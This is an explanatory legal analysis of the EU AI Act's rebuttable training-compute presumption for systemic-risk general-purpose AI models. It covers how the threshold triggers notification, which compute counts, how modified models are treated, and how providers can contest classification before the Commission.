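# Rebuttable thresholds in AI regulation: presumptions a developer can contest and designation below the line

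## What it means for a threshold to be a presumption

Laws on advanced AI often impose heavier duties on models above a numerical threshold. For the largest models, the threshold is usually set in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A legislature can make the threshold decisive, so that every model above it is subject to the duties, or it can create a presumption that models above it are subject to them, which the developer may contest. Laws of the second kind usually also let the regulator designate particular models below the threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets a contestable threshold of 10^25 FLOP for the most capable AI models.

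### One model just above the line

Suppose a company trains a language model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations, 10% above the EU threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, estimates that the French model Mistral Large used the same amount and the Chinese model GLM-4 used 1.2 × 10^25. The company thinks its model is unremarkable because the model writes decent summaries but trails the leading models on hard tasks.

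Under a conclusive trigger, that opinion is irrelevant, because crossing the threshold settles that the obligations apply, whatever else is true of the case. The company can still dispute the compute count, but once the count is settled above the threshold, the obligations apply. Such a dispute matters when a model is near the line. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the two usual ways of estimating training compute and found that they differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is more than enough to move this model across the line.

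Under a rebuttable presumption, the company can also concede the count and try to show that the model lacks the capabilities the count stands for. If it succeeds, the duties don't apply, but if it fails or never tries, it has the same duties as under a conclusive trigger.

Lawyers call the two parts of this rule the basic fact and the presumed fact. The basic fact is the one that somebody measures, here training compute above a set number. The presumed fact follows without separate proof, here that the model has capabilities that bring systemic risk, roughly the risk of harm on the scale of a whole society. In the standard courtroom example, once a party proves that it properly addressed and posted a letter, the court must accept that the letter arrived unless the other side brings sufficient evidence that it did not. This requirement distinguishes a presumption from an ordinary inference,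 which a court may decline to draw. A regulator with a compute presumption can therefore treat a model as highly capable without testing it.

### Who has to prove what

How much a presumption helps the regulator depends on what the company has to do to defeat it. The burden of proof determines which side must bring the evidence and loses if it falls short. It covers two duties that can be separated. One is to produce some relevant evidence, or lose at once, and the other is to persuade the decision-maker, which a party fails to do if the evidence is evenly balanced. The standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be. In civil cases, as Bronstein notes in a chapter on the burden of proof, the main standard is the preponderance of the evidence, which requires the fact to be more likely than not.

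American lawyers have long disagreed about which duty a presumption moves to the other side. On the "bursting bubble" view, only the duty to produce evidence moves. Once the opponent produces enough evidence to put the presumed fact in doubt, the presumption disappears, and the party that relied on it must persuade the court without it. *"Shifting" Approach* (2014), a section of a practice manual on evidence, describes the rival view, on which the presumed fact stands until the opponent convinces the court that it is more likely false than true. Federal Rule of Evidence 301, which the study-aid publisher Crushendo reproduces, leaves the duty to persuade with the party that originally had it, although an earlier draft of the rule would have moved it.

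This difference can decide a case. Suppose the company submits test results that put its model well behind the leaders, the regulator has other results that put it close to them, and nobody can tell which set is the better guide. If the company only had to produce evidence, it has done so, and the regulator must now prove high capability. The regulator cannot, so the model leaves the class. If the company had to persuade, it has failed, and the model stays in the class. Article 51 of the AI Act contains the EU presumption, but the consolidated wording on the European Commission's *Article 51* page includes no standard of proof. A provider can therefore infer rather little about its chances from the fact that the EU line is rebuttable.

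### What the provider stands to avoid

The AI Act puts its duties on the provider, meaning the person or company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A lower layer of duties applies to every general-purpose AI model, which is a model of significant generality that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The *General FAQ* from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gives a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP of compute and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission accepts that some models above this number are not general-purpose and that some below it are. Providers in the lower layer must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training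 content.

The next class up is general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or systemic-risk models for short. This class depends on high-impact capabilities, which the European Commission's *Article 3* text defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Systemic risk is a risk specific to these capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

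Under Article 51, the regulator presumes from the compute count that a model has high-impact capabilities. Under the European Commission's Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the presumption is instead that the model belongs to the systemic-risk class. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, reads Article 51 as requiring both the capabilities and a systemic risk in the defined sense. On that reading, a provider whose model is as capable as the leading ones could still argue that it is harmless.

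Membership brings four further duties under *Article 55*:

- The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. These include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
- It must keep track of serious incidents, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory arm for these models.
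- It must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on.

Providers that release a model as open source are exempt from some of the lower layer's paperwork, but not from these obligations. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce them. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

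### Two errors and two corrections

The threshold sorts models by compute, but the class is meant to contain the risky ones. Models therefore fall into four groups, depending on whether they are above or below the threshold and whether they are risky.

| | Model carries systemic risk | Model does not carry systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Above the line | Rightly caught | Wrongly caught: the line is over-inclusive, and rebuttal can release the model |
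| Below the line | Wrongly missed: the line is under-inclusive, and designation can bring the model in | Rightly left alone |

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases that its purpose does not require, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that its purpose does require. Erben and colleagues think the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is already over-inclusive because it captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They recommend raising it to 10^26.

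Any fixed number is likely to go out of date, because the Act ties high-impact capabilities to what the leading models can do. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. That is about forty times the compute of the hypothetical model above, which even then would have had little claim to match the leaders. A higher number would help only for a while. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its conservative scenario, in which investment stalls, still had 61 by 2030.

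*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) offers a possible example of the opposite error, in which a model below the threshold poses systemic risk. ESM3 is a protein biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. The paper calls classification above the threshold "automatic", which is too strong for a presumption, but its main argument does not depend on the word, because the Commission could place ESM3 in the class by an individual decision. ESM3 would first have to qualify as general-purpose, which is harder to establish for a protein model than for a chatbot. Models below the threshold can also pose risks for more ordinary reasons. An earlier edition of the European Commission's *General FAQ* mentions a model's reach, its scalability and its scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out tasks in several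 steps).

If a threshold is conclusive, a legislature can only trade over-inclusion against under-inclusion. As Heim and Koessler note in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a low threshold risks over-inclusion and a high one under-inclusion. Rebuttal and designation let the law correct each error separately. A developer can use rebuttal to remove a model that crossed the threshold but doesn't carry the risk. Designation is a regulator's decision to place a particular model or company in the regulated class, and it can cover a risky model below the threshold. A law needs both mechanisms to correct both errors, because rebuttal can only shrink the class that the threshold sets and designation can only enlarge it.

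Both rebuttal and designation can introduce errors. A provider with a good legal team may persuade the regulator that a risky model doesn't belong in the class, and a regulator may designate a harmless one. Rebuttal relies on the provider, which knows the model well and has every reason to contest the presumption. Designation relies on the regulator to find models below the line, because their providers, which have the best information, would rather stay unnoticed.

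### Why the line counts compute

Capabilities are what matter, but a model's training compute can be known much earlier. According to Recital 111, people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once it is on the market and in use, which is late for a rule meant to prevent harm. *Recital 112*, the next passage in the preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the computing resources up front. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the start of the final pre-training run, the long main phase of training, that a model will cross the line.

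The measurement is also fairly simple arithmetic. One method multiplies hardware by time. In Heim and Koessler's example an NVIDIA A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs 312 trillion operations a second at its rated speed, so a week of work comes to 1.9 × 10^20. Reaching 10^25 would then take about 53,000 chip-weeks, or roughly a thousand chips running flat out for a year. (Real training runs fall short of the rated speed and need more.)

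The other method needs no hardware records. It uses the approximation

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in its training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, which makes 2.43 × 10^12 operations per token. Over some 15.6 trillion tokens the total is 3.8 × 10^25. A developer can fill in both numbers before training starts.

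Heim and Koessler list other advantages of using training compute as the threshold. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and how well a model predicts its data, and better prediction tends to go with greater capability. A developer that cuts compute to stay under the line will generally get a weaker model, whereas it might lower its score on a particular benchmark without making the model much weaker. A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model itself. Using more compute also costs more, so the threshold excludes most small developers. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^25 operations at about $7 million, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and experiments; the Commission's earlier FAQ gives a figure of tens of millions of euros. Capability tests and risk estimates are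 closer to what the regulator wants to know but much harder to carry out, and a regulator can't count a model's users until people start using it.

Compute tracks prediction error, which tracks capability, which tracks risk. Each of these relationships is imprecise, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires, and models can now gain ability from extra computation while they answer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing training-compute regime regulates this extra computation.

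Heim and Koessler therefore argue that the threshold should serve as a first filter, and that closer examination of the model should determine which safeguards it needs. They hold that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and less definitive its consequences should be. Making the threshold rebuttable makes its consequences less definitive, but they may still be too burdensome, given the obligations Article 55 places on a provider that stays in the class.

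## How the EU presumption is triggered and notified

Under Article 51(1)(a) of the AI Act, as the European Commission reproduces it, suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, should establish whether a model has high-impact capabilities. Article 51(2) provides a shortcut by presuming that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Article 52(1) then gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission.

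Most of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, though they don't bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission's guidelines require notice in fewer cases than the Act does. Under the European Commission's *Article 52* text, a provider must notify when its model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which is high-impact capabilities at any level of compute. The guidelines recognise only two triggers, crossing the compute line and substantially modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities. If a company matched the leading models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the line, its model would be in the systemic-risk class, with all the duties, from the moment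 it had those capabilities. But on the Commission's reading the company would owe no notice, so the Commission would have to find the model itself.

### When the notice falls due

The two-week notification period starts when the model crosses the compute threshold or when the provider knows that it will. Providers usually know in advance, because they allocate computing resources before training starts. The European Commission therefore expects a provider to estimate the cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. A notice may be due before the provider is certain, once it can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold.

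Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically know their training plans one to three weeks before the final run, so notification can be due before training starts. A provider that settles its plan three weeks before the start must notify at least a week before training begins, while one that settles it a week before has until a week into the run.

The duties for models with systemic risk start later than the notice. Under the guidelines, they apply once the model meets the condition, which for a presumed model presumably means when its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. A training run as large as Llama 3.1's, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, reaches that point about a quarter of the way through, while a run that ends at 1.02 × 10^25 reaches it in the last 2%.

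If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the model's cumulative compute during training and for the rest of the model's lifecycle. The European Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as work on the same model, even after release, so a new version number doesn't reset the count. However, Recital 111, which explains cumulative compute, refers to activities that enhance the model "prior to deployment". A provider that kept training a model after releasing it at 9.5 × 10^24 operations could cite those words to exclude the later compute, although the instruction to monitor the whole lifecycle suggests that it counts.

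The notice must give the estimated compute in FLOP to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. The provider files the notice through EU SEND, the platform that the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page requires for such documents, and may attach arguments against the presumption.

It is less clear whether a company must notify the Commission of a model that it never releases. The duty falls on providers, which by definition place a model on the EU market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that an in-house model is out of scope. The question matters in practice because, according to OpenAI, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role when the company's models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face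 in July 2026. The Commission's guidelines count a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU, so a model that runs part of a company's customer service looks covered. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a model that exists only for an experiment probably is not. It is less clear whether a model that helps to build the company's next commercial model is covered.

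### Which compute counts

As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. An annex to the guidelines gives examples.

| Counts towards the 10^25 | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming that only diagnose the model |
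| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training the existing models whose parameters the developer merged or used as a starting point | Training a parent model from which the new model learned by distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score outputs during training |
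| | Exploratory research and failed experiments that taught only the staff something |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so a developer can't lower its total by training with coarser and cheaper arithmetic.

The exclusion for distillation weakens the measure most. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can acquire much of the stronger model's ability, but the compute used to train the stronger model, usually far more than the new model's own, isn't counted. If the outputs are private, the developer must add the compute that generated them, which is generally small by comparison. The Commission also excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public material. This seems to let a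 developer lower its own total by publishing synthetic data it has made, but that is unlikely to happen often because competitors could then use the data.

### An estimate on either side of the line

Providers may use any method of estimation, including 6 × parameters × training tokens for a large language model of the dense kind, which uses all its parameters on every token. Take a model with 100 billion parameters:

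15 trillion tokens: 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

17 trillion tokens: 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) = 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP

The model crosses the threshold at about 16.7 trillion training tokens. With 15 trillion, it stays below and its developer does not have to give notice. With 17 trillion, it is presumed to be among the most capable models in the world. The notice must round total compute to two significant figures, so the total for 17 trillion tokens becomes 1.0 × 10^25, which does not show that the model is above the threshold.

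The formula covers only the training itself, and the other items in the annex can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose that 600 billion of the 15 trillion tokens are private synthetic data, written by a model of the same size, and that the developer generated ten tokens for every one it kept. Of the 6 operations per parameter, about 2 run a token through the model and 4 work out how to change the parameters. Generating a token requires only the first 2, so it takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, and generating 6 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24. This raises the total from 9.0 × 10^24 to 1.02 × 10^25. If the developer were allowed to leave out the discarded samples, the total would be 9.1 × 10^24.

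The European Commission accepts an estimate of training compute if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30%. If the estimate is 9.0 × 10^24, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. If it is 1.02 × 10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from 7.1 × 10^24 to 1.33 × 10^25. A model with any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 could therefore be on either side of the 10^25 threshold. For the 100-billion-parameter model, that range corresponds to training on 13 to 24 trillion tokens.

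Counting chips instead doesn't remove the problem, because the total depends on the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. Five million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, come to 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP at half that speed and 1.07 × 10^25 at 60%. A developer that must estimate before the run starts has to guess this share. The 1.4-fold difference that Erben and colleagues found between the two usual methods is also within the tolerance. If the true figure is 9.5 × 10^24, estimates of 8.0 × 10^24 and 1.12 × 10^25 are both acceptable, but only the higher one leads to a notice.

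So a provider near the threshold has some choice about whether to notify, if it can defend its estimate. Under the guidelines, it should document its assumptions and the uncertainty, which the Commission can then check. The tolerance applies to the estimate, but Article 51(2) depends on the computation used. A provider that honestly estimated 9.0 × 10^24 but actually used 1.1 × 10^25 probably has a good defence against a fine for late notice, though its model still exceeds the threshold.

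### Models built on other models

The European Commission regards a company that further trains another developer's model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the company that modified it must send its own notice and take on the duties that apply to systemic-risk models. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

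To meet the criterion with Llama 3.1, a company would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP on the modification, a third of the model's 3.8 × 10^25 and more than the threshold for a new model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and calls it primarily forward-looking. It made the criterion relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat models of different sizes unequally.

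When a company modifying a model neither knows the original's training compute nor can estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of the threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. For a model as large as Llama 3.1, that is roughly a quarter of the compute a better-informed company could use before becoming a provider. When original providers keep their compute secret, their customers can therefore become providers after using less compute.

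A different problem arises when another company further trains a model from just below the threshold. Suppose the original model took 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and the second company adds 3.5 × 10^24. That is more than a third of the original compute, so the second company becomes a provider. Under the annex, the compute used to train the parameters it started from also counts toward its total, which is therefore 1.25 × 10^25, and it must notify. If it adds only 2 × 10^24, the combined total is still over the threshold at 1.1 × 10^25, but the company doesn't meet the one-third criterion and the original provider has done no further training. It seems that nobody then has to notify, unless the Commission finds a significant change in the model on other grounds.

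### If the provider stays silent

Under Article 52(1), the Commission may designate a model that presents systemic risks if it learns of the model without having been notified. For a model above the threshold, designation confirms a status the model already had. In the Commission's view, the provider's duties begin when the model meets the condition, even if designation comes much later. When the Commission designates a model below the threshold under the criteria in Annex XIII, the duties begin only when it informs the provider. A provider that fails to notify the Commission for a year is thus a year behind on its risk assessments and incident reports, as well as in breach of the duty to notify. It also misses the usual chance to contest the presumption, because under the Act, providers present their arguments with the notification.

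The provider also risks a fine under the Act of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, and for the largest developers it amounts to billions of euros.

The duty to notify began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission expected providers that were already training a systemic-risk model for later release, or planning to train one, to notify it within two weeks. The Commission could already designate models, but it could not enforce the duties or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

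If a developer doesn't notify the Commission of a model, the Commission can designate it only after learning that the model exists. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers and a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models to report the developers of those models. Both could help, since a developer's engineers know how much compute it used and its customers may notice that a model is unusually capable.

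### The public record so far

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It is unclear whether a list has been published. In its press release on the start of enforcement, the Commission did not mention a list, any designation or the number of notified models.

The AI Office has been using its other powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about Article 55. It must therefore have had a working idea of who those providers were, from notices or its own research. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went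 to dozens of companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but didn't name the recipients.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman described the Act as "fully enforced" and raised the possibility of recalling models. The Commission would not discuss which model versions were available in the EU. By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Without a list of the models in the class, outsiders can't tell whether a model is missing because its provider successfully contested the presumption or because the provider never sent a notice.

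Outside estimates of how many models are above the threshold are a poor substitute. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) attributes to Epoch AI a count of 12 notable models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, a threshold ten times higher, by the start of 2027. The count of 12 is probably too low or covers a narrower set of models.

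The threshold was still 10^25 in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended other parts of the Act but did not change Article 51. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. If the Commission adopted the 10^26 that Erben and colleagues recommend, the 100-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold only after training on about 167 trillion tokens.

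## How a provider can rebut the EU presumption

Under Article 52(2) of the AI Act, a provider that notifies the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP can argue in the same notice that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. Article 52(3) sets out when the Commission must reject that argument.

### The wording of Article 52

Under Article 52(2) of the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider whose model meets the requirement in Article 51(1)(a) can present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, "exceptionally", the model's "specific characteristics" mean it does not present systemic risks.

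The word "exceptionally" implies that most models above the line belong there. That was a reasonable expectation when 10^25 FLOP was close to what the leading models used. But Erben and colleagues think the line already catches too many models, and if they are right, the providers with the best arguments have ordinary models. Suppose 60 models are above the line and 40 of them are far behind the leaders. Those 40 are too common to be exceptions, yet each of their providers has a sound case. If the Commission treated rarity as a condition, the presumption would become harder to rebut as the threshold became less accurate. "Exceptionally" is better read as the legislature's prediction of how often providers would succeed. This reading fits Article 52(3), which gives the grounds for rejection and repeats the phrase about specific characteristics but leaves out "exceptionally".

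"Specific characteristics" limits the provider to facts about its own model. The provider can't argue that compute is a crude measure of risk, since that is true of every model. The company's small size or good safety record shouldn't help either. "Sufficiently substantiated" rules out assertions without evidence, but the Act does not specify how much evidence is sufficient.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider can satisfy Article 52(2) by showing either that its model lacks high-impact capabilities or that it doesn't present systemic risks. The guidelines rely on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities can't present systemic risks in the Act's sense. Read literally, the phrase "although it meets that requirement" would limit Article 52(2) to providers that admit their model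 has high-impact capabilities, meaning it is as capable as the leading ones, but deny that it is dangerous. A provider that thinks its model is less capable would then have no procedure for rebutting the presumption.

Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject a provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated "and" the provider was not able to demonstrate the absence of systemic risk. Read literally, this requires rejection only when both conditions are met. If a provider filed thorough evidence that fell just short of demonstrating its point, the Commission would not have to reject the arguments. It would not have to accept them either, and no part of Article 52 describes an acceptance. The Commission will probably treat the two conditions as a single test, because it is hard to call arguments sufficiently substantiated if they fail to establish their conclusion.

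### From the notice to the decision

The procedure comes almost entirely from the guidelines. A comparison by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025), shows that the working paper the Commission consulted on in spring 2025 did not address notification in detail, and that the final guidelines explain more fully how to contest classification.

Under the guidelines, a contest has these steps:

1. The provider files its arguments with the notice, which is often due before training starts.
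2. The Commission assesses them. If it intends to reject them, it first sends the provider a draft decision.
3. The provider may respond to the draft and see the Commission's file, apart from confidential material.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments and gives its reasons.

The rights to respond and to see the file come from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees good administration. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the decision.

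Providers facing a fine have more detailed protection than those contesting their classification. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers model evaluations and proceedings for fines, but not contests under Article 52. It gives a provider accused of an infringement at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes, and lets the provider's outside lawyers and technical experts see most of the file without redactions. A provider that contests its classification has no guaranteed minimum time to answer the draft decision. However, the regulation also requires the Commission to consider the right to be heard whenever it sets a time limit under the AI Act, and the wording of this rule seems to cover contests.

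The notice comes so early that a provider may have only forecasts to put in it. Article 52(2) refers to arguments presented "with" the notification, which could exclude test results that arrive months later. In its FAQ on the Act, however, the European Commission says it may consider new information once it becomes available. It doesn't commit to doing so, and a provider that submits no arguments with its notice can't be sure that the Commission will consider any it submits later.

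The guidelines state that filing arguments does not suspend the duties of a systemic-risk provider. Even a provider with a strong case must comply with Article 55 from the moment its model crosses the threshold until the Commission accepts its arguments.

### What each outcome changes

If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, it confirms that the model is in the class and that the duties began when the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a). If the Commission accepts them, the model leaves the class only when the Commission informs the provider.

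This rule for acceptances is a little odd. If the Commission accepts that a model never had high-impact capabilities, the model never met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and its provider arguably never had the duties. Presumably the Commission would answer that the presumption held until the provider rebutted it. A provider that skipped its risk assessment while waiting for the decision, and then won, could take the question to court, but it would be risking large fines.

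The rule also affects whether contesting the presumption is worthwhile. Much of the work under Article 55 comes before and around a model's release. If a successful contest is decided after release, the provider has already done that work and avoids only what remains for the rest of the model's lifecycle.

A provider whose rebuttal is accepted must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it emerges that the decision relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission may then reverse its acceptance. Suppose a provider shows in March that its model's capabilities are unremarkable, then trains it further and connects it to software tools in September. The guidelines treat the result as the same model, so the provider can't rely on the March decision if the changes are substantial. The Commission can also designate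 the model under Annex XIII, whose criteria extend beyond capabilities. It could therefore return a model with unremarkable capabilities to the class because of the model's impact.

If the Commission designates a model under Article 52(4), Article 52(5) lets the provider ask for reassessment six months later. A provider whose arguments the Commission rejected under Article 52(3) has no equivalent right. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a decision may take account of uncertainty in the evidence and set conditions for a future reassessment, which partly fills the gap. Without such conditions, a provider above the threshold is worse off when seeking reassessment than one below it whose model the Commission designated.

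### Denying the capabilities

Most contests are likely to be about capability, because that is what the EU presumes and what a provider can test. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider should include what it knows about the model's achieved or expected capabilities. If the model doesn't exist yet, the provider should include forecast benchmark results, for example from a scaling analysis, which involves training smaller versions and extrapolating their results to the planned size.

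The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, training techniques, types of input and output, expected tool use and context length (how much text the model can process at once). Some of these details can weaken the provider's case. A model that learned from a stronger one by distillation may be far more capable than expected from its compute, and tool use can make a model with modest test scores considerably more useful.

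The Commission will then weigh the benchmark results and other evidence against the model's training compute, including how far it exceeds the threshold. Compute therefore counts twice, first to trigger the presumption and then as evidence against the provider. This is defensible because a model at fifty times the threshold is more likely to be among the leading models than one just above it. But the Commission can learn little from that multiple unless it also compares the model's compute with what the leading models now use. For example, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold, used less than a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3.

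#### How convincing the evidence must be

The guidelines place the "burden of adducing evidence" on the provider. This burden includes persuading the Commission as well as producing evidence, because under Article 52(3) a provider that "was not able to demonstrate" its case loses. American lawyers might read the phrase more narrowly, as a duty only to produce evidence, after which the Commission would have to prove that the model is highly capable.

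It is less clear how strong the provider's arguments must be. According to the guidelines, the Commission will ask whether the provider has presented sufficiently substantiated arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The quoted phrase is not in Article 52, but it matches the test for large platforms in the EU's Digital Markets Act, which the EU courts have already interpreted.

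If "manifestly" means the doubt must be obvious without a close weighing of evidence, the word matters in cases that are not clear either way.

| What the evidence shows about the model | Provider need only produce evidence | Provider must persuade on balance | Provider must raise manifest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| As likely as not to be among the most advanced | Provider wins | Provider loses | Provider loses |
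| Somewhat more likely not to be | Provider wins | Provider wins | Provider probably loses |
| Plainly not among them | Provider wins | Provider wins | Provider wins |

A provider with a middling case could argue in court that the Commission had applied a stricter test than the Act allows. The legislature had the wording of the Digital Markets Act available when it wrote Article 52 of the AI Act, and it left "manifestly" out. The guidelines don't bind providers, and the Commission can't use them to change the law. The Commission seems to have been more careful to follow the Act's text elsewhere. According to Orrick, the working paper proposed a rebuttable presumption for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, but the final guidelines replaced it with an "indicative criterion" and no longer mentioned legal presumptions there. Orrick gives no reason for the change, but the Act contains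 no presumption on that point.

The provider might still gain little by winning this argument. Article 52 requires it to demonstrate that the model does not present systemic risks. Under the Commission's guidelines, it only has to call the presumption of high capability into question, though it must do so "manifestly". A court that struck out "manifestly" might well restore "demonstrate". The provider would then have to prove that a model that has not finished training does not present systemic risks, which isn't obviously easier.

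#### A comparison that moves

The Act measures a model against the most advanced ones, so under the guidelines the level for high-impact capabilities isn't fixed, and the Commission expects it to rise. A benchmark score that would have put a model among the leaders in 2024 may help to rebut the presumption in 2026. Because the compute threshold has stayed at 10^25, providers can probably now make a good argument for more models that the model lacks high-impact capabilities.

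The date of the comparison also matters, because the Commission will assess whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". A provider might notify in January, before training, and expect to finish in June with a model about as good as January's leaders. Even if the leaders are well ahead by June, the provider's rebuttal would fail under the wording of the guidelines, unless the Commission uses its discretion to consider later evidence.

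The Act also leaves open how many models count as the most advanced, which could mean the best model from each of three companies or the top thirty. It does not specify whether a model must match the leaders in overall capability or only at one dangerous task, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that providers' own criteria still partly define what "frontier" means. If so, the Commission has to judge a provider's challenge against a standard that its competitors helped set.

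In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh object to comparing models with a moving state of the art, because a new release can push an older model out of the class even though the older model's use and risks have not changed. They add that when progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models are the most advanced. Both objections are sound, but the procedure limits the damage from the first. The older model's training compute never falls, so the presumption continues to apply, and its provider has no express right to contest the classification years after its notice. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that the class may change with the state of the art and as society adapts to more advanced models, but neither the Act nor the guidelines provide a routine way for an ageing model to leave the class.

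### Conceding the capabilities and denying the risk

A provider can also concede that its model is as capable as the leading models but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* expressly allows arguments that a model lacks systemic risk "for other reasons" than weak capabilities. How far such an argument can succeed depends on whether high capability alone is enough to classify a model as having systemic risk.

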